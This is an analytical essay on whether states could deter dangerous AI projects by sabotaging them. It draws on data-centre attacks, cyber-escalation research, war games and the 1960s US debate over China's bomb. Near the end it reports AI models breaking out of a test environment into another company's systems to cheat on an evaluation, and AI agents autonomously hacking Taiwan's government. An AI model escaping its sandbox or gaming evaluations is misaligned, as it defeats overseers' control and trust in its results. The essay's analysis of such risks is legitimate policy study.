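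So the buildings were out of use for more than six months, but most of the work done in them was not interrupted for that long. An AI developer could lose a data centre for a similar period and would probably find it harder to move its work elsewhere. A bank's payment system can run in almost any data centre with room for it, but a frontier training run needs a very large number of AI chips working together, and few places have that many to spare. Justin Copie, who runs a company that works with AWS, told Haranas that people don't realise how scarce AI computing capacity is.

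The reports do not describe any delay to a frontier project. The nearest link to AI is in *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*, which says that the American military runs a version of Anthropic's Claude on AWS. The military did not disclose whether the attacks had affected this system. The case shows that drones can put large data centres out of use for a long time, and that their owner can survive the loss. Amazon planned to spend $220 billion in 2026, mostly on new infrastructure, and kept building in Louisiana. A smaller company, or one with most of its chips in one place, would have suffered much more.

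### What makes AI projects easier or harder to delay

Frontier developers concentrate their chips in a few very large sites because training works best when the chips are close together. Delaney gives this concentration as one reason to think sabotage could work. Replacing what is lost is also slow, because advanced chips are scarce and large data centres take a long time to build. Both depend on long supply chains, so a shortage of one item can hold up a whole project.

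Losing a site does more damage when a developer's chips are concentrated there. In a hypothetical case, a developer that spreads its chips evenly over five sites and loses one for six months loses a fifth of its computing power for that time, equivalent to 1.2 months of its full capacity. If the lost site held 60% of the chips, the loss would be equivalent to 3.6 months. Even then, the developer might stop serving some customers and move its most important training run to the remaining chips, if those are suitable. The frontier project would then lose less time than the company as a whole.

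Wildeford and Delaney expect the concentration to decrease. They note that developers could move training to other facilities, spread it over several, or put data centres underground. In the comments on their essay, a defender of MAIM suggested that states which value the standoff might agree to keep their computing centralised so that their projects stayed vulnerable. A government would then have to accept a known risk to its most valuable industry, which the Gulf attacks have made harder to justify. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* reports that the Emirates are considering underground data centres.

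Developers save copies of a model at intervals during training, so that a failure doesn't force them to start again. If a developer saves a copy every day, a sudden breakdown sets it back by at most a day of training plus the time needed for repairs. The delay can be much longer if a problem goes unnoticed, because the developer has to go back to the last copy it trusts. Good monitoring therefore limits the delay as much as good backups do.

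Doubt about a model could cause a delay even if the model is undamaged. Delaney points out that China might tamper with an American model or merely claim to have done so, and that either could keep the American government from trusting the model with military work. A false claim would take almost no effort, but it would lose its effect if developers checked the model and found nothing wrong.

Researchers who lose a data centre still know how to train the model and can keep improving their methods. If methods keep improving at the rate Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe, a developer that lost half its chips could, about eight months later, train the same model just as quickly on the remaining half. Its competitors would have improved too, so it could still lose its lead, but sabotage would not have kept the technology out of reach for long.

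This protection may weaken as AI takes over the research. Human researchers can keep thinking without the chips, although they can run fewer experiments. A hundred thousand automated researchers would stop working until they had other chips to run on, even if copies of them survived elsewhere. The projects that MAIM's supporters most want to deter would then also be the easiest to slow down by destroying equipment.

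Having several developers protects a country more than it protects any one company. Suppose a country has three frontier developers, with the second a month behind the leader and the third three months behind. An attack that sets the leader back by four months delays the country by only one month, because the second developer takes the lead. To delay the country by four months, a rival has to set back all three. If each attack has an independent 50% chance of success, the chance that all three succeed is 12.5%. The average delay to the country is then about 1.1 months, compared with two months if the leader were the only developer. Merging the companies into one national project, as some Americans have proposed, would remove this protection.

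The same defender of MAIM suggested that stealing a rival's model weights is arguably a form of sabotage, since it narrows the gap between the two states. But theft does not delay the victim, so it would not help a government that fears the rival will lose control of its AI.

### What an operation would gain on average

Suppose that a developer leads its foreign rival by six months, and that the rival's government plans an operation with a 50% chance of costing the developer four months. The expected delay is

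0.5 × 4 = 2 months

Half the time the operation cuts the lead from six months to two, and half the time it leaves the lead unchanged, so the average lead afterward is four months. One operation of this kind can't close the gap even when it succeeds, so the government would need at least two successes.

The chance that further sabotage succeeds depends heavily on whether the developer discovers earlier attempts. Arquilla calls advanced cyber tools "wasting assets" because the victim repairs the weakness they exploit and becomes more alert. Barzashka saw the same effect in Iran. The table compares a developer that never notices the sabotage with one that does. If the developer notices, the chance of success falls from 50% on the first attempt to 20% on the second and 10% on the third.

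| Attempts | Expected delay, unnoticed | Chance of closing the lead, unnoticed | Expected delay, discovered | Chance of closing the lead, discovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 months | 0% | 2 months | 0% |
| 2 | 4 months | 25% | 2.8 months | 10% |
| 3 | 6 months | 50% | 3.2 months | 15% |

Three sabotage attempts have a 50% chance of closing the gap if none is discovered. If the first is discovered, the next two together add only 1.2 months to the expected delay, so a saboteur has a strong reason to stay hidden.

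These numbers leave out several things that could change the result. A developer that discovers sabotage has to investigate and may then work under stricter security. If that slows its research by 10% for a year, it loses another 1.2 months, as much as the two later attempts delayed it. New attack tools may also become cheaper as AI gets better at finding software flaws, which would make it easier to replace a tool that stops working after one use. The developer would remain more cautious, and it might also keep receiving extra money from its government, which could make up for the lost time.

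Open attacks, such as drone strikes, don't depend on secrecy, so the attacker can repeat them as long as it has drones and the target remains within reach. During the Second World War, the Allies needed several attempts to destroy a plant in occupied Norway that made heavy water for the German nuclear programme. Another raid added little danger because the Allies were already at war with Germany, but each further attack between two nuclear powers at peace would add a great deal.

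A larger expected delay does not always make an operation more attractive. Delaney's most extreme example, which he thinks could set American AI back by years, is a nuclear explosion high above the country that damages electronics over a wide area. A government that did this would risk its own destruction to avoid being dominated. The actions it could take without starting a war have the smallest and least certain effects. Delaney's forecast requires a delay of at least six months, which is longer than a single success in the example above would cause.

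The saboteur may not find out how much delay it caused. International inspectors regularly visited Natanz and published counts of its centrifuges, yet experts still disagreed about whether Stuxnet had delayed Iran's nuclear program by two years or not at all. AI developers have no such inspectors. A government that secretly damaged a training run would have to rely on spies to learn whether it had set the developer back by days or months, and the developer might be looking for those spies at the time.

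## Do spying and sabotage steady a rivalry or inflame it?

When a developer finds a foreign spy in its systems, it has to work out what the spy was there to do, and its government has to decide how to respond. Scholars of cyber conflict have studied this problem for more than a decade, mostly for power grids and nuclear weapons. Their theories mostly predict escalation, though most of the evidence they have gathered shows governments reacting calmly.

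### Why a spy can look like a saboteur

Buchanan's 2017 book *The Cybersecurity Dilemma* applies the security dilemma, an old idea from international relations, to hacking. In a security dilemma, one state's efforts to protect itself frighten its rivals, whose efforts to protect themselves frighten it in turn. Hacking makes this worse because a government that wants to be able to damage a foreign network in a war usually has to break in long beforehand to study it, whereas it can build a missile at home. An owner who finds the intruder can't easily tell whether it is collecting information, preparing for a possible war, or about to strike.

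States also break into foreign networks to defend their own. Buchanan describes a case from the documents Edward Snowden leaked, in which NSA hackers got into five computers that Chinese hackers were using. The NSA learned whom the Chinese hackers planned to target next and what tools they had, which helped it protect American networks. If the Chinese had discovered the intrusion, they would have had little reason to believe its purpose was defensive.

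*Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020), by Buchanan and the political scientist Fiona Cunningham, considers what would happen if the United States or China discovered during a crisis that the other had hacked its networks. The paper points out that discoveries are more likely in a crisis, because both sides expect trouble and search their networks harder. An intruder who has been reading files for years may therefore be found in the week when the intrusion looks most threatening. American policy acknowledged that a rival could mistake spying for preparation to attack. Chinese writings acknowledged that the two are hard to tell apart, but did not discuss how the confusion might lead to war. The two countries also had no crisis channel specifically for cyber incidents. Buchanan and Cunningham conclude only that the risk of accidental escalation "cannot be dismissed", not that it is likely.

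MAIM would make this confusion more dangerous. A developer that finds a Chinese intruder today can reasonably guess that the intruder wants to copy something. If Beijing had announced that it would sabotage any project that went too far, the same intrusion would look like the first step in carrying out the threat. Buchanan thinks the reaction would also depend on how important the network is and how much the two governments trust each other. An intruder in the office chat system would probably cause less alarm than one in the computers that train the models.

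### Systems that do more than one job

In *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation* (2020), James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace examines how hacking could start a nuclear war that nobody wanted. He focuses mainly on the networks that governments use to detect attacks and command their nuclear forces. A government might mistake spying on those networks for an attack, malware meant for an ordinary military system might spread to them by accident, or a government might blame the wrong country.

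The danger of accidental escalation is greatest where the same systems serve both nuclear and non-nuclear operations. The United States uses some of its communications and early-warning systems for both, and China and Russia may do so too. A hacker trying to disrupt a conventional battle could therefore appear to be trying to disable the other side's nuclear forces. American policy in 2018 explicitly kept open the option of a nuclear response to an attack on such systems.

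In Acton's example of misplaced blame, the United States was preparing to bomb Iraq in February 1998 when it discovered that someone had broken into its military networks. Richard Clarke, a White House official, recalled that people assumed Iraq was responsible, but the hackers were teenagers from Canada, Israel and the United States. Acton adds that a government may also mistake an ordinary breakdown for an attack if it believes that its rival's hackers are good enough to leave no trace.

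AI data centres also serve several purposes. The American military runs a version of Claude on Amazon's cloud, which banks and shops also use. If Chinese hackers tried to slow a training run and accidentally disabled software that American officers were using, Washington might think a military attack had begun. This extends Acton's argument, but the case is weaker than his because losing a commercial AI service would not stop the United States from launching its missiles. The danger would be more serious if armed forces came to rely on such services in a war.

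Separating military AI from commercial AI would reduce the risk of accidents but could make deliberate attacks more attractive. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* makes this point about nuclear networks. An attacker is more willing to strike a separate network with a few large hubs because it can be more confident of hitting its intended target and doing lasting damage. In a tangled network, the attacker is less sure of the effect and so has less reason to attack, but any attack is more likely to hit an unintended target.

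### Threats that have to stay secret

A threat deters only if the other side believes it. *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* (Gartzke and Lindsay, 2016) explains why threats to hack are hard to make believable, which it calls the "cyber commitment problem". If a government describes its ability to damage a network in enough detail to be convincing, the victim can use the details to repair the weakness. If the government stays vague, the victim can't tell the threat from a bluff. Stuxnet took years and hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, but software companies fixed the flaws it used within weeks of its discovery.

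Unlike secret access to a rival's systems, nuclear weapons can be revealed without losing much of their value. The Soviet Union could parade its missiles through Red Square and let American satellites count its submarines, because knowing about a missile did little to help anyone stop it. Gartzke and Lindsay think this openness did as much as fear to keep the peace. Each side knew roughly what the other could do, so they were less likely to fight over a mistaken belief about who would win. Secret access creates that kind of mistaken belief, because the victim doesn't know about the advantage the attacker thinks it has.

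The problem is less severe for a government with many ways to disrupt a project. Suppose it has five independent methods, each with a 50% chance of working when needed. The chance that at least one works is about 97%. If it reveals one to prove its capability, and the developer finds two more while looking for others, the remaining two still give it a 75% chance. A government with only one method would have none left after revealing it. Gartzke and Lindsay also accept that a reputation for skill can discourage rivals in general, and they think the United States probably benefited in this way from Stuxnet and the Snowden leaks. Both revelations were unintended, and American officials considered them very damaging.

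MAIM's supporters can therefore rely on the general belief that AI developers are easy to disrupt, without naming a specific method. That belief may be enough to worry a developer, but it is less useful in a crisis, when a government wants its rival to stop a particular project by a particular date and the rival's own security staff report no problems. Threats to use missiles or drones don't have this drawback, so the most believable threats are also the most likely to start a war.

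### What has happened so far

The main record of hacking between rival states is the Dyadic Cyber Incident Dataset. Modern War Institute's *Tracking Competition in Cyberspace* describes its second version, which covers 433 publicly known incidents from 2000 to 2020. Researchers collected press and technical reports on each incident and rated its severity from one to ten, with ten meaning it directly caused mass deaths. Spying made up 61% of the incidents, simple disruption 28%, and more serious damage 10.7%. A few incidents were rated five or six, and none were rated higher.

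The victim made a concession in only 2.8% of the incidents, or about 12 of the 433. Most of the hackers were spies who demanded nothing, so this figure doesn't show how often threats fail. But it offers little evidence that mild sabotage will get a rival to negotiate.

The dataset measures how severe the incidents were, not how often they led to retaliation. It also leaves out anything that stayed secret, which could include the most successful spying and some retaliation. Even so, if any of these incidents had led to a war between major powers, people would know about it. The Cato Institute similarly concluded that cyber operations "to date have not been escalatory", but warned that American policies favouring pre-emptive operations could change this.

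Experiments have mostly found restraint too. The Monkey Cage (2018), a political science blog, describes a survey experiment in which 800 people recruited online chose how to respond to a crisis. About 52% tried to calm things down, 30% chose a minor diplomatic or economic escalation, and only 18% preferred escalatory options. In related games, people playing China tended to wait, gather intelligence and lobby other countries. Good Authority reports that the almost 1,100 American citizens in another survey experiment regarded nuclear retaliation for a cyberattack as excessive. That makes vague American warnings of nuclear retaliation somewhat harder to believe.

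Restraint can still include retaliation. Leal and Musgrave (2023), in *Hitting back or holding back in cyberspace*, found that the American public supports answering a cyberattack with a similar one. Sukin and Hedgecock argue that retaliation is more likely but milder when the attacker can deny responsibility. Together, these suggest that sabotage between AI powers would lead to further sabotage, much as in the tabletop exercises Abecassis described, more often than to missile strikes.

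*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) reports a war game that came closer to a real crisis than online surveys of the public, who are poor substitutes for a president's advisers. Many of the 580 players had government, military or technical experience. They formed 115 teams, each acting as the cabinet of an invented nuclear power whose neighbour had seized a disputed region. In a second, more severe crisis, the neighbour invaded and was considering a nuclear first strike. The researchers told some teams that they could probably disable the enemy's nuclear command system by hacking, and told some that the enemy could probably do the same to them.

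| What the team believed | Put nuclear forces on alert in the milder crisis | Used nuclear weapons in the severe crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Only we can disable the enemy's system | 41% | 21% |
| Each side can disable the other's | 38% | 11% |
| Only the enemy can disable ours | 28% | 0% |
| Neither side can | 28% | 0% |

Teams that thought they might lose control of their own nuclear weapons became more cautious unless they could also attack the enemy's command system. Theories about fear would predict the most nuclear use by these teams. The only teams to use nuclear weapons believed they could stop the enemy from firing back. Schneider and her colleagues conclude that overconfidence was more dangerous than fear. In the severe crisis, just over 30% of the teams that could not hack the enemy's command system still included such an attack in their plans.

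The nuclear results come from about ten teams, so the exact percentages are not very reliable. The teams also had a hacking tool that was deliberately made unrealistically powerful, and no opponent responded to their moves. But the finding about overconfidence is relevant to AI sabotage, because a government that thinks it can secretly disable a rival's project may take risks it would otherwise avoid. Stuxnet's history suggests that such a government could easily overestimate what its tool will achieve.

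In the game, some teams that feared losing control of their weapons gave junior commanders permission to fire, or handed the decision to a machine. These measures make a country harder to disarm, but they also make an accidental launch more likely. A government that expected hackers to disable its AI might make a similar mistake, for example by letting the AI run with fewer ways for people to shut it down.

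### Why the calm might not last

If none of 433 incidents led to a major war, the chance that a similar incident will do so is very probably below 0.7%. But a 0.7% risk repeated a hundred times gives about an even chance of at least one war. The record is consistent with both that risk and a risk of zero, and it provides almost no evidence about incidents of a different kind. Buchanan and Cunningham noted in 2020 that the United States and China had not had a military crisis since both developed serious hacking forces in the mid-2000s.

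It therefore matters why cyber operations have caused so little trouble. One explanation is that they usually do little physical damage. An article in War on the Rocks observes that states therefore expect to lose less both by carrying out an attack and by tolerating one. Another explanation is that governments are used to spying and expect it. Taiwan's National Security Bureau counted an average of 2.4 million attempted intrusions a day against government networks in 2024. Lee (2026) writes in *Dark models* that when he visited Taiwan in July 2026, people mentioned the number in almost every meeting, without much sign of alarm.

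Both explanations would still apply to spying on AI developers, but they apply less well to sabotage on the scale that MAIM needs. An operation like those in the dataset would probably not start a war, but it would probably not stop a government that believed it was about to dominate the world either. An operation that set the leading American project back by six months would do much more damage than most recorded incidents, and the American government might regard it as an attack on the country's future. The evidence of calm therefore supports the claim that rivals can spy on one another without fighting, but does little to show that they can safely disable one another's projects.

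The stakes could also change how leaders respond to spying. A president who sees AI as an important industry would treat an intrusion as theft, but one who thinks national survival depends on AI might act before finding out what the intruder wanted. Gunitsky discusses the political scientist Nathan Sears's argument that states make dangers to humanity worse when they treat them as ordinary questions of national security. Gunitsky also doubts that nuclear theory is much help here. Deterrence worked on governments because they had cities and populations to lose, whereas an AI that has escaped human control has neither. MAIM avoids part of this objection by threatening the government that builds the AI, but only while that government can still stop the AI.

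Schneider's war game is slightly reassuring on this point. Its second crisis threatened the survival of the players' invented country, and the great majority still avoided nuclear weapons. But the players knew they were in no real danger, so leaders in an actual crisis might act differently.

### What the two governments say about AI

Leaders who do not believe that AI threatens their survival have little reason to take the risks that either MAIM's supporters or its critics expect. In September 2026 China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an essay listing six major risks from AI. Martin (2026), in *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*, reports that Chen named Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking. Chen expected hacking to become a contest of "AI versus AI", but he did not accuse anyone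 of using either model against China.

Chen's first concern was political. He wrote that "hostile forces" could use AI to spread rumours and stir up confrontation cheaply and on a large scale. Cowhig (2026), in *2026*, a post on his translation blog, writes that the ministry also warned about the use of AI to spy on China and create weapons. These are serious worries for a security minister, but they are about American AI as a better tool for familiar kinds of harm, not as something that could leave China helpless.

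The warning also did not mean that China wanted to slow down. Chen called for a system to control the risks so that AI could develop in a healthy and orderly way, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). Rao's *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (2026) reports that Beijing turned down American suggestions of a slowdown.

An essay in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, expressed fears much closer to those behind MAIM. It warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at Carnegie, called this the strongest language on the subject yet in such an authoritative Chinese publication.

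Loss of control would endanger China whether the AI was American or Chinese, so the *Qiushi* essay supports restraint at home as much as sabotage abroad. It could also support an agreement with Washington. An essay in a party journal is a sign of what officials may discuss, but it does not commit the government to any action.

American leaders have talked mostly about competition. When industry leaders said in September that AI development needed to slow down, President Trump responded by announcing a new agency called AI Force. Opponents of a slowdown worried that China would catch up. American security agencies have complained about Chinese companies copying American models, and the NSA has warned about the danger to encryption. These statements are about theft and hacking, not about a Chinese project that the United States would act to stop.

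Washington and Beijing may have fears they have not made public, and either may have secret plans for sabotage. But a state that wants to deter its rival has to tell the rival what it will not tolerate, and neither government is publicly known to have done so. They do not yet seem to be practising the kind of deterrence that Hendrycks and Khoja describe.

### The American debate about China's bomb

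In the early 1960s the United States considered attacking a rival's most important technology project, China's nuclear weapons program, but decided against it. President Kennedy and some of his advisers thought a Chinese bomb would be extremely dangerous. The historians William Burr and Jeffrey Richelson, who reconstructed the debate from declassified papers, found that the options included air strikes and sabotage teams sent from Taiwan. In July 1963 Kennedy had his envoy Averell Harriman find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would join in or at least accept American action, but Khrushchev was not interested.

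In 1964, Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, advised against attacking China's nuclear facilities. He expected a small Chinese arsenal to make little difference to the balance of power, and thought China would use it cautiously. An attack might miss unknown facilities, and China could rebuild the ones it lost. He thought an attack would probably only delay the program, while doing the United States serious political damage. That September, President Lyndon Johnson's senior advisers agreed that they would rather see China test a bomb than launch an unprovoked attack. They left open a strike if the two countries were already at war for some other reason.

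American intelligence, meanwhile, misjudged when China would test its first nuclear bomb. In August 1964 analysts knew that a test site in western China was nearly ready, but thought the test would probably not happen until after the end of the year. China exploded the bomb on 16 October. The analysts had also expected it to use plutonium, but it used enriched uranium. If the American government had planned to wait until the last safe moment to act, it would have missed that moment.

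This case counts against the prediction that states will act to stop a frightening technology. American leaders held back even though they had a huge military advantage and China could not have answered with nuclear weapons of its own. The Soviet Union considered a similar attack in 1969, when Soviet and Chinese troops were fighting on their border, but did not carry it out either. A Soviet diplomat had asked an American official how Washington would react.

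A supporter of MAIM can reply that the United States held back because it could live with a Chinese bomb. It would still have had far more nuclear weapons than China, whereas a country that lost the race to superintelligence might have no way to protect itself. The reply is fair, but it depends on leaders being convinced of that danger in advance. Kennedy's fears were strong too, and they weakened once officials looked closely at what a few Chinese bombs could do and what an attack would involve. Israel's decision to bomb Osirak shows that a different government can reach the opposite conclusion, but Iraq, like China in 1964, had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, while the United States and China now both do.

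### When AI does the hacking

Most research on cyber conflict assumes that people carry out the operations, but in July 2026 attackers used AI agents against Taiwan's government. The Israeli security company Dream, whose findings Lee describes, called it the first nearly autonomous AI attack on a government. Over four days, up to eight agents mapped 21 government systems, got into at least 85 accounts and took more than 2,500 personnel records, then turned towards the nuclear safety agency and several energy companies. Taiwan confirmed an intrusion by AI agents but did not name the attacker or report any disruption.

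If an operation that once took months takes days, a government has less time to react between discovering an intruder and possible damage. Working out who is responsible is usually slow, and Acton warns that in a crisis leaders may have to decide before investigators have finished. AI may also speed up the investigation, but it can't speed up a meeting between two governments in the same way.

AI could also make attackers harder to identify. Dream could not determine which model the agents in Taiwan had used. Lee argues that operations using Chinese models are harder to trace because their developers, unlike Anthropic and OpenAI, do not report criminal misuse. The Taiwanese security company TeamT5 found that hacking groups linked to the Chinese state more than doubled their attacks after they started using DeepSeek and other freely available models. Anyone can download such models, so their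 use in an attack is weak evidence of which country was behind it.

Investigators can still identify hackers when they have enough time. In August 2026 the American Justice Department seized websites belonging to a hacking operation that had run since 2018. Its operators worked for a Chinese company whose clients included the Ministry of State Security and the army, and its targets included NASA, the Senate and Department of Energy laboratories. Eight years after the operation began, the United States responded by taking away the hackers' tools and publishing what they had done, which fits the record of calm responses.

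AI agents could carry out an intrusion that no person ordered, a possibility Buchanan and Acton did not have to consider. Gunitsky mentions that in July 2026 OpenAI's models broke out of a closed test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, to cheat on an evaluation. Both companies are American, and no government mistook the incident for an attack. If the models had broken into a Chinese developer's systems during a crisis over Taiwan, Chinese officials would have had good reason not to believe OpenAI's explanation, even though it would have been true.

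Acton wants heads of government to approve any operation that touches another country's nuclear command systems. He also thinks agreed rules can help even if nobody can fully verify compliance. In 2015 Presidents Obama and Xi agreed that neither country would hack to steal intellectual property for the benefit of its companies, and in 2018 American counterintelligence officials reported less Chinese hacking than before the agreement. A sensible addition would be a rule that only a president may authorise sabotage of a frontier AI project. To follow that rule, each government would also need to control its AI agents well enough to prevent them from turning a spying operation into sabotage without an order.
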